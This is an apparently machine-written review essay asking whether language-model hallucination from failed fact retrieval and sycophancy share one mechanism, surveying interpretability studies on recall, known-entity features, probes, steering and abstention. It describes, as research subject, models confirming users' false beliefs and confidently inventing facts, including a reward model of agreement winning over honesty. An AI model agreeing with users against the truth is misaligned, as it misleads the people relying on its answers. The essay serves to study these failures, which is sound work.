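# Over-compliance and failed factual retrieval in language models: one mechanism or two, and how to tell them apart

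## Two explanations for a confident wrong answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It answers factual questions well enough that many people use it as a reference work, but it sometimes gives false answers that read just like the true ones. Researchers mostly explain these errors by saying either that the model failed to find the fact and answered anyway, or that it gave the answer the user seemed to want.

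Two invented exchanges show the difference. In one, a user asks for the birth year of Halvard Brekke, a minor Norwegian bridge engineer, and the model answers 1871. The parish register gives 1884, and few other documents mention him. In the other, a user writes "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks for confirmation. The model agrees, although the capital is Canberra.

The Brekke answer looks like a failure to retrieve the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, draw nearly the same contrast, between birthdays and country capitals. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it never saw in training. Capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely invent them. Even for Brekke, the model has learned what a good reply looks like, and 1871 fits because it is a four-digit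 year that suits a bridge engineer of his period. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the process as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

The Sydney answer looks different, since Canberra almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data. The usual explanation is that the user's opinion influenced the answer. The same work attributes this influence to the later stage of training, in which human judgements of the model's replies shape its behaviour. That stage makes the model helpful, but it also leaves a tendency to agree with users rather than contradict them.

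However, an exchange may not have the cause it seems to illustrate. Sydney is the larger and more famous city, so a model that couldn't reliably recall the answer might have named it without encouragement. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, point out that people give way to others more easily when they are unsure. A model may likewise yield because it is uncertain, and evaluators then record the result as sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds deference to authority and avoidance of conflict to the possible causes, and objects that a single agreement score measures how much a model agrees but not why.

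A third view is that the Brekke answer was also an attempt to please the user. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, argue that a model that makes up an answer to an unanswerable question is putting the user's unspoken expectation of an answer ahead of admitting ignorance. They compare this to people lying because the truth would be socially awkward. If they are right, the invented birth year and the yes to Sydney are examples of the same behavior.

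### The terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement, whatever its cause. Both replies are hallucinations, and the Sydney reply can also be sycophantic. It is therefore more useful to distinguish the causes of a wrong answer than to ask whether it is hallucination or sycophancy.

Retrieval failure means the model does not produce the correct fact, either because it never learned the fact or because it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) use HK− for errors from ignorance and HK+ for errors made despite knowledge. The error about Brekke's birth year probably comes from ignorance.

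Retrieval failure alone does not produce a false statement, because the model could abstain by saying "I don't know", rejecting the premise of the question, or otherwise giving no substantive answer for lack of knowledge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, also count a request for clarification as abstention and keep it separate from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. So the Brekke error has two parts, a missing fact and a reply given without it. The third view can explain only the reply, since eagerness to please does not account for the model's failure to learn 1884.

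Over-compliance, the broadest of the "pleasing" terms, means sacrificing truth, safety or integrity to do what seems to be requested. It includes acts that involve no false statement, such as following a harmful instruction. Sycophancy is the narrower case of over-compliance with a belief or preference that the user has shown, and the most important examples here are agreements with a false factual belief. A user cue is anything in the prompt that shows what the user believes or wants to hear, such as "I think Sydney is the capital". A bare question about Brekke contains no user cue.

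### How over-compliance can swallow every error

That last point makes the Brekke example the hard one to classify. The user had no birth year in mind, hinted at none, and had no reason to prefer 1871 to 1884. The answer is over-compliant only in the sense that the user wanted an answer and the model gave one.

But every question comes with a wish for an answer. Suppose a user asks for 17 times 24 and the model gives 398 instead of 408. The user wanted a number and got one, so this error would also count as over-compliance. The user wants an answer just as much when the model gets the product right, so that wish alone cannot explain why one reply is true and another false. A made-up birth year could also be called a failure to comply, since the user wanted the real one. If any wrong answer counts as an attempt to please, then "over-compliance causes hallucination" is true by definition and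 no experiment could test it.

Gao and colleagues use their broad definition of compliance to predict that the internal activity behind invented facts will also affect behaviour on tasks where compliance takes other forms. Testing this prediction is a fair way to justify such a broad concept, but it requires an independent way to recognise compliance in those other tasks.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for example by weakening the reply's factual grounding or leaving out a correction. The cue can be implicit, so wanting an answer could arguably count as one. The second condition mostly rules this out, because a shift has to be measured against another reply. The natural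 comparison is the reply the same model gives without the cue. If a user says "I think Sydney is the capital" and asks for the capital of Australia, we can remove the opinion and check whether the model answers Canberra, but the Brekke example has no opinion to remove.

Researchers can still vary the pressure to answer. A user might write "I have to put some year on this form" or "tell me if you don't know". If the model invents a date in response to the first prompt but abstains in response to the second, the pressure contributed to the error, which supports the third view. If it invents a date for both, calling the error over-compliance explains little. Even this test is somewhat imprecise, since a model that abstains when invited to is also complying.

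Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, apply a stricter rule to cases like Sydney. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they analyse agreement only on questions the model answers correctly when prompted neutrally. This makes the cases clearer but excludes the ones that interest Guo and colleagues, which involve half-known facts, where uncertainty and the user's opinion may well act together.

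### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position there is a running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If h is the residual stream at one position, a layer does roughly this, leaving out a rescaling step:

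h′ = h + attention output

h (next layer) = h′ + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from many attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Information can move between positions only through these heads. The word "Sydney" is near the start of the user's message and the answer forms after the message ends, so if the user's opinion changes the answer, some heads must have carried that information forward. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the program turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again.

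A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from this internal activity. They record the activity during many true and false answers, then fit weights that separate the two groups. Gao and colleagues use a sparse version, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero and leaves only a few neurons. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a simpler method. They average the activity over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and treat the difference as a direction. A new case scores high if its activity points in that direction.

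AUROC, the usual measure of such scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activity, but not whether the model uses it. A probe for false answers might just be detecting that a name is obscure.

Researchers have to intervene in a model to learn what causes its replies. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, or scaling the activations of chosen neurons up or down, and observing how the replies change. A strong intervention may put the network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Patching reduces this problem by using activations from a real run. A researcher runs the model once on a neutral question about Australia's capital and once on the Sydney message, then copies the activations at one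 place in the neutral run into the same place in the other. If the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra, that place carried at least part of the user's influence.

### What "the same mechanism" could mean

The claim that made-up facts and sycophancy share a mechanism could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

They may mean only that the two errors look the same. Both replies are confident and false, and their wording doesn't distinguish them. Sadi and colleagues, following earlier work by Callegari and Simonsen, caution that similar outputs from different systems need not come from similar mechanisms, and the same caution applies to two errors by one system. Repeating the questions may also show that the errors look less alike than they first seemed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language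 Models* uses "confabulation" for answers given without enough knowledge, which tend to be arbitrary and to contradict each other across repeats. If someone asks the model each question twenty times in fresh conversations, and Brekke's birth year keeps changing while the answer about Sydney is always yes, then the two errors differ in outward form too.

Or they may mean the same training pressure. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states this idea most exactly. It models a learner choosing between agreeing with a user and being honest. The source of reward approves agreement with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The learner does not know these probabilities and wrongly assumes that a single number θ determines both, with agreement approved at rate θ and honesty at rate 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a world in which both are approved at high rates.

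Suppose agreement earns approval at a rate of p_S = 0.6 and honesty at a rate of p_H = 0.8. A learner with a correct picture would settle on honesty because it earns approval more often. A learner with the faulty picture that mostly agrees sees an approval rate near 0.6, infers that honesty would earn about 0.4, and keeps agreeing. In this model, the learner is certain to settle on honesty only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. Xu and colleagues describe hallucination by replacing agreement with "fluent but false" and honesty with "truthful"; the mathematics is unchanged.

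This is a neat result about form, and the paper presents it as a conceptual generalisation, without a new theorem. It does not show that the two pressures are the same. The reward for agreeing and the reward for sounding fluent are separate quantities, so a developer could correct one without changing the other. If correcting the reward for agreeing reduced sycophancy but the model still invented birth years as often as before, that would count against a shared pressure. A difference in when the failures arise would also count against it. A base model has had next-token training but no tuning as an assistant. If base models invent dates freely but show no pull towards a user's opinion, and the pull appears only with preference tuning (further training towards replies that people, or models of their judgements, rate higher), then different stages of training cause the two failures.

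The shared-decision-step explanation holds that, as the model runs, one step determines whether it gives a substantive answer, and that both errors are failures at that step. For Brekke, the step should have led to "I don't know". Its role with Sydney is less clear, because the right reply there is a correction rather than an abstention. A defender might answer that both cases require blocking the reply the prompt invites. This version predicts that an intervention at this step should change both replies. The prediction fails if researchers can make a model abstain on people like Brekke while it goes on confirming Sydney. Patching results would also count against the explanation if they showed that the user's opinion changes which city the model favours but not how the step that determines whether to answer works.

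The most specific claim is that the same neurons or attention heads help cause both errors. Gao and colleagues make this claim about neurons. Vennemeyer and colleagues set out the logic of a test for different kinds of sycophancy, which is easy to apply to these two errors. Disturbing a shared mechanism should change all the behaviours it produces, whereas if each behaviour has its own mechanism, steering can change one and leave the others unchanged.

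Selective steering is fairly strong evidence against a single mechanism, although Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their linear methods could miss some shared structure. A change in both errors together is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because neurons that make the model more assertive about everything would also change both, and so might a disturbance strong enough to degrade the model in general. Finding separate neurons would not refute Xu and colleagues' argument, since one training pressure could produce two quite separate sets of components.

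## How a model retrieves a fact and how retrieval fails

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model must identify the person, gather what it learned about her, and select her language instead of her profession or birthplace. Each of these steps can fail even when the user has expressed no opinion. A false answer is therefore weak evidence of over-compliance unless we know that recall was working.

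### The steps of recall

The Merkel example comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), which summarises earlier research as a three-stage process. The name spans more than one token, and "Angela" alone could refer to many people. In the first stage, early attention heads therefore copy information from the first part of the name to its last token, where the residual stream comes to represent Merkel in particular.

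Feed-forward layers then add attributes that the model learned to associate with her, such as German, chancellor and Berlin. This step, which researchers call enrichment, happens mostly in the early layers, and the standard account is that the knowledge is stored in those layers' feed-forward parameters. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates an idealised version in which a single feed-forward layer, at the token "Jordan", combines the parts of a name and adds the associated fact.

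The answer forms at the last position, after "is". Attention heads carry the requested relation, mother tongue, to that position, and heads there copy the matching attribute from "Merkel". The model's representation of the relation is partly separate from its representation of the person. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers isolated the relation at the last position and moved it into other prompts.

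The same paper notes that several mechanisms contribute to the answer and that their effects add up. With invented numbers, suppose the mechanisms that depend on the subject give 3 points each to "German" and "Berlin" and 1 point to "Russian", which Merkel also speaks. The mechanisms that depend on the relation give 2 points to each language and none to "Berlin". "German" then has 5 points, and its two rivals have 3 each. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If no other word scored well, the probability of "German" would be

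e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e³) ≈ 0.79

and "Berlin" and "Russian" would get about 0.11 each.

### How recent work has changed the picture

Much of this account comes from causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activity at one place at a time to see where this recovered the answer. The results suggested that feed-forward layers at the last token of the name were important for recall, and encouraged the idea that each fact is stored in a particular layer.

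Hochman and colleagues call that idea simplistic. They ran the Merkel prompt and the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is English. At the position of the name, they replaced the activity in some layers of the Merkel run with activity from the Gates run and checked whether the model still answered "German". In their illustration, the information about Merkel had to pass through layers 4 and 8, but the model could still answer "German" when the layers between them processed Gates instead.

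They repeated this search on 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The attribute was available early, on average by layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. However, it usually took several layers to build, and for about 80% of the facts a second set of layers could also build it. The experiment forces the information through these backup routes, so the models may not use them in normal operation.

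The relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers to recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies questions whose answer depends on a date, such as who led a country in a given year. In four models, the year changed the representation of the subject, and information about the year also reached the last position directly, where feed-forward layers then favoured the right candidate. On this view, recall largely consists of selecting among several facts the model has stored.

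These maps mostly describe successful recall. Hochman and colleagues included only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their work shows what recall requires but not which part failed when a model gave a particular false answer.

### Where recall breaks

Sometimes the model never learned the fact. If a prompt asks for Halvard Brekke's birth year, the subject may contribute little beyond "Norwegian" and "engineer", while the request for a birth year still favours four-digit numbers. Adding these contributions then produces a plausible year.

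Ignorance of this kind is much more common in small models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models the opening of a Wikipedia article, stopping just before a fact, and tested whether they could supply that fact. Google's Gemma 3 failed to reproduce 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

In other cases the model has stored the fact but represents the subject poorly. If Merkel's name gave only 1 point to each candidate in the invented example, "German" and "Russian" would tie at 3 and "Berlin" would fall to 1. The model would still name a language, but quite possibly the wrong one. Some models have features that respond to known or unknown names and affect whether the model answers at all. A name can also lead the model to the wrong subject. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B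 which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76.

A model can identify the subject correctly and still give a wrong answer. If the request for a language had no effect in a question about Germany, "Berlin" would score as high as "German". More often, the wrong answer is of the right type. When asked which ocean the Java Trench belongs to, Mistral 7B answered "Pacific" under one prompt and "Indian", the correct answer, under another. A user's stated opinion can also affect the result by raising the score of the answer the user suggested.

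The hardest failure to explain is when the model represents the correct answer internally but doesn't output it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option in the residual stream and another to find the option the model would choose. Both probes worked, and they often picked different options. The probe for the correct option improved sharply after the middle layers.

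The wording of a false answer rarely shows which of these failures produced it, and the model's internal activity may not show it either. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when a model retrieves a wrong fact, its internal states look just like those behind a correct answer. If so, a probe for false answers will tend to miss these errors.

### Errors despite knowledge

To separate HK− errors from HK+ errors, researchers need a rule for deciding what a model knows. Simhi and colleagues, who introduced the labels in 2024, took questions from two large factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They put each question to the model six times, each time after three example questions and answers. The model chose the most probable token at every step for one reply and sampled with moderate randomness for the other five. They treated the model as having the knowledge if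 all six replies contained the exact correct answer, and labelled the error HK− if none did. They set aside questions where only some of the replies did.

They then repeated the known questions in prompts that might cause errors. The mildest, the "truthful" setting, contained only an instruction to be factual and precise. Others were written in the voices of different people, or described a student called Bob who needs half marks on a hard test and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. The harshest, "snowballing", placed other questions with wrong answers before the real question. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), added "realistic" prompts, which human raters judged to be neutral.

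The table gives the percentage of known questions that the models then got wrong, as a range across Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Prompt setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Different voices | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Bob's test | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

Models can make errors on facts they know even when simply asked to be accurate. When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama answered "polar bear", but it switched to "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

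These numbers partly measure how sensitive the models are to any change of prompt. For example, the truthful prompt contains one worked example instead of the knowledge test's three, so the instruction may not have caused the wrong answers. But question difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors, because models that knew the same answers mostly got different questions wrong. In HACK, among the questions both models in a pair knew, only 9–16% of those that either model got wrong were missed by both.

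Two interventions support the division between HK+ and HK−. In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but never more than about 3% of HK− errors. In the follow-up, they instead steered 48 attention heads away from false answers and towards correct ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK− errors.

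Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. The gap between the two rates is therefore good evidence that the labels reflect a real difference in what the model knows. But some HK− answers also improved, which suggests that the six-answer test misses some of the model's knowledge. Steering also had no effect on most HK+ errors.

A detector separates the types of error less well. In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the residual stream to sort answers into correct, HK+ and HK−. Its accuracy was 60–70% in the snowballing setting and about 50% in the milder ones, compared with a third for random guessing. The residual stream therefore contains some information about the cause of an error, but the classifier mislabels too many answers to diagnose individual ones.

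### False answers given with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows the answer but still errs is uncertain between candidates. They used prompts in the voice of a child with a school project and the prompt about Bob. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

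Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors still counted as certain. HACK later found 9–43% with the more natural prompts. "Certain" covers a wide range here, since the threshold for the base version of Mistral was a probability of about 0.5. Tuning the model as an assistant made its errors more confident. About a fifth of them had a probability of at least 0.5 before tuning, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 afterward.

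Some of the certain errors also recur across prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of them appeared under both the child's prompt and Bob's, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Random noise would not produce that much overlap. A system that abstains only when the model is uncertain will let these errors through, as Simhi and colleagues confirmed for three such methods.

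These answers resemble the reply that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in that the model confidently gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. But here no user has suggested the false answer, and the truthful and realistic prompts contain no hint of one, so this kind of error need not come from over-compliance. Preference tuning cannot have caused the errors either, because the models in the table are base models.

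The wish for an answer alone cannot explain these errors either, because it was also present when the same model answered the same questions correctly six times out of six. Extra pressure to guess made little difference. The prompt about Bob raised the error rate by less than three percentage points over the truthful prompt for every model and both sets of questions. The snowballing results are more ambiguous, because a model that continues a run of wrong answers could be said to comply with that pattern.

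The rule that Vennemeyer and colleagues use to screen out ignorance does not remove known answers that change whenever the prompt changes. Some of these will happen to change to the answer the user suggested and be miscounted as sycophancy. A fair test has to measure how often the same change happens when the added text contains no opinion, and subtract those cases.

### Facts that a model recognises but rarely produces

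Gekhman and colleagues studied facts that are harder still to get out of a model. They define knowledge by ranking. Take every pair made of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, give each answer a score, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. K depends on which scores are used to rank the answers. External scores use the probabilities the model assigns to words, including the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Internal scores come from a probe on the model's hidden activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than any external score.

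For the Volvo question, for example, Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put only three pairs in the right order, because "BMW" was far ahead and "Volvo Buses" had a probability near zero. Asking the model to verify each answer put five pairs in the right order. The probe ordered all eight correctly but gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, so a perfect ranking doesn't require a high probability for every correct answer.

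The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The internal K exceeded the best external K by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of the questions, even though the model had never produced it.

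*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) seriously challenges this result, arguing that most "hidden" knowledge is already visible in the model's output scores. When models judged whether statements were valid, the difference between their "yes" and "no" scores ranked valid statements above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887–0.980. A probe added only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The models still gave wrong verdicts because their cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. Changing the prompt moved the cut-off but barely changed the ranking.

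A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the findings in *Inside-Out*, because K compares rankings, and shifting every score by the same amount leaves a ranking unchanged. A more damaging result in the critique is that, when models generated answers freely, ten surface features of the answer predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. A probe might therefore be detecting what correct answers tend to look like. *Masked by Consensus* raises a related doubt, citing work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes built for one model.

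Gekhman and colleagues reduce but don't eliminate this risk by ranking competing answers to the same question, many of them generated by the model itself. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that models rank answers better than they produce them, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a model can fully know a fact it never states in 1,000 attempts.

### Does "having knowledge" depend on the test?

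The same error can fall into different categories depending on the test. Suppose a model knows where Oasis played their first gig but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If researchers ask it only the second question, six times, it fails every time and they record HK−, meaning the model lacks the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues, who use this example, would classify the fact as stored but not recalled.

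They say a model "encodes" a fact if it usually supplies the fact in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original Wikipedia context. It "knows" the fact only if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the leading models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly.

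Obscurity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts on the most visited pages and 94.5% of those on the least visited, but its recall of the encoded facts fell from 85% to 63%. Reversed questions were also harder for the models than direct ones, except when the models could choose the answer from a list. By this measure, many errors that earlier researchers would have attributed to missing knowledge are failures to recall encoded facts.

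That doesn't settle the case of Brekke, because every fact in the study comes from Wikipedia and his birth year is in a parish register. *LUMOS* (2026) objects more generally that tests of knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. Without that check, HK− means only that the prompts researchers tried did not produce the answer.

The HK+ label has a different weakness, because six replies to one prompt, sampled with little randomness, are not six independent tests. A model that guesses "Indian Ocean" for the Java Trench may give that answer all six times. Some HK+ errors could therefore be guesses that changed with the prompt. Researchers should repeat the knowledge test in several wordings before using the label.

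Neither problem means that these errors are attempts to please the user, because none of the tests requires the user to favour a false answer. Calderon and colleagues give another reason to suspect retrieval. They let models trained to write out intermediate reasoning do so before answering. The models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

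## How a model comes to answer or to say it does not know

The two explanations could both apply when a model lacks a fact, such as Halvard Brekke's birth year, and either answers or abstains. A tendency to satisfy the user might push the model towards answering, but it might also answer for reasons unrelated to the user, such as failing to detect that the name is unfamiliar. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know what makes a model abstain.

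### Abstention as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's assistant models, declines to answer unless something suppresses that default. It summarises a longer paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how features inside the model activate or suppress each other. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to a recognisable concept.

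In this account, a "can't answer" signal is on by default when a user asks a question and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses the default and allows an answer. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

This can go wrong when a name is only somewhat familiar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the default signal has a strength of 5 and the model abstains if any of it is left. Jordan's name subtracts 8, so the model answers. Batkin's subtracts nothing, so the model abstains. A name that appeared now and then in the training text might subtract 6. The model will then answer whether or not it has the fact the user asked for, because the amount subtracted depends on how familiar the name is.

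Anthropic finds that when a model recognises a person's name but knows nothing else about them, it can produce a plausible answer instead of saying it does not know. Anthropic calls this a misfire. The usual example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress abstention even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

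The researchers could also cause the error on purpose. When they activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features, the model stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

If invented facts usually arise this way, a false signal of familiarity causes them, and the user's wishes play no part beyond leading the user to ask the question. However, Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The user's expectations could still influence the answer through computation that the method misses.

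Language models in general do not abstain by default either. As Anthropic points out, a model must always guess during next-token training. Claude's habit of declining comes from later training against hallucination, and other developers may have trained this habit into their models less strongly or not at all.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some months before Anthropic's account, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

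x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the residual stream at one position, each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, so only a few directions are used to describe each x. Many of these directions correspond to a single recognisable concept, and researchers treat them as features.

To find features for familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They gave the base model unfinished statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". If the model got at least two attributes right, they counted the name as known. If it got them all wrong, they counted the name as unknown, and they dropped everything in between. Then, at the last token of each name, they computed a separation score for every feature:

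s = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7 for players (0.8 − 0.1). For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours features that respond to familiarity in general over features that respond only to, say, famous athletes.

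The best candidate features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

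Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of the same model, which Google had tuned as an assistant. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and steered it by adding a feature's direction, at about twice the size of the residual stream, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model abstain almost every time, and it also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstention slightly, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown. They also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction, which cut abstention sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

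The features came from a base model, which has had no training to abstain. Name recognition therefore seems to develop during next-token training, and assistant tuning then links abstention to it. The link can be weak, so a model may represent a name as unfamiliar and still reply as if it were familiar. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

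The same features also affect recall, so the step that determines whether the model answers is not fully separate from the steps that find the answer. The attention heads that copy facts from the name to the last position attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even when the name was known. When steering makes a model abstain, it may therefore do so partly by interfering with recall.

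Factors other than a name's familiarity also matter. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that, when read just before the reply, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73 among the questions the model answered. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about which answers would be wrong, even though the model still gave them.

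### What the features do at ordinary values

Steering this strong may push the features far beyond their usual values, so it is weak evidence of how the model normally comes to abstain. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the Gemma features with this problem in mind.

They first confirmed the published findings. On 800 names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown names, the published steering method raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. Ferrando and colleagues had identified abstentions by searching for stock phrases. That rule gives an abstention rate of 92.3% for the same steered replies, so part of the published near-total effect came from the scoring.

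Che and Li then set the unknown-name feature to chosen values on 400 new questions about unknown names. Without any edit, the feature's median value was about 5 and its maximum about 32. The published steering drives it to about 118. Che and Li compared that value with 15.5, which is higher than about 95% of the unedited values.

| Unknown-name feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
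| Set to 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to 118 | 49.0% |

The ordinary value moved abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so the true effect may be zero. The extreme value moved it by 12 points, well short of the 46 points from the published steering. The gap is probably because Che and Li edited only the last token of the name here, while the published method also changes the tokens after it.

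The test of the known-name feature compared prompts that use a common or a rare name for the same thing, so it didn't need steering. For example, "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" ask about the same video game. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the known-name feature's value. If the feature caused the gain, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should raise accuracy.

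Intervening on the known-name feature at the last token of the name changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. When Che and Li instead copied the whole residual stream at that position, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain. Whatever helps the model answer was therefore present at that token, but not in the known-name feature. The feature seems to be a by-product of recognition rather than a cause of good recall. This result concerns only accuracy, so the feature could still influence abstention.

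### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure that influence, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped feature values between them, so every value came from a real prompt. In an installation, they copied the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question and counted how many more abstentions resulted. In a removal, they copied the value the other way and counted how many abstentions disappeared.

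Write A(K) for the ordinary rate of abstention on known names and A(U) for the rate on unknown names. Let A(K←U) be the rate on known names after installation, and A(U←K) the rate on unknown names after removal. Then

installation = [A(K←U) − A(K)] / [A(U) − A(K)]

removal = [A(U) − A(U←K)] / [A(U) − A(K)]

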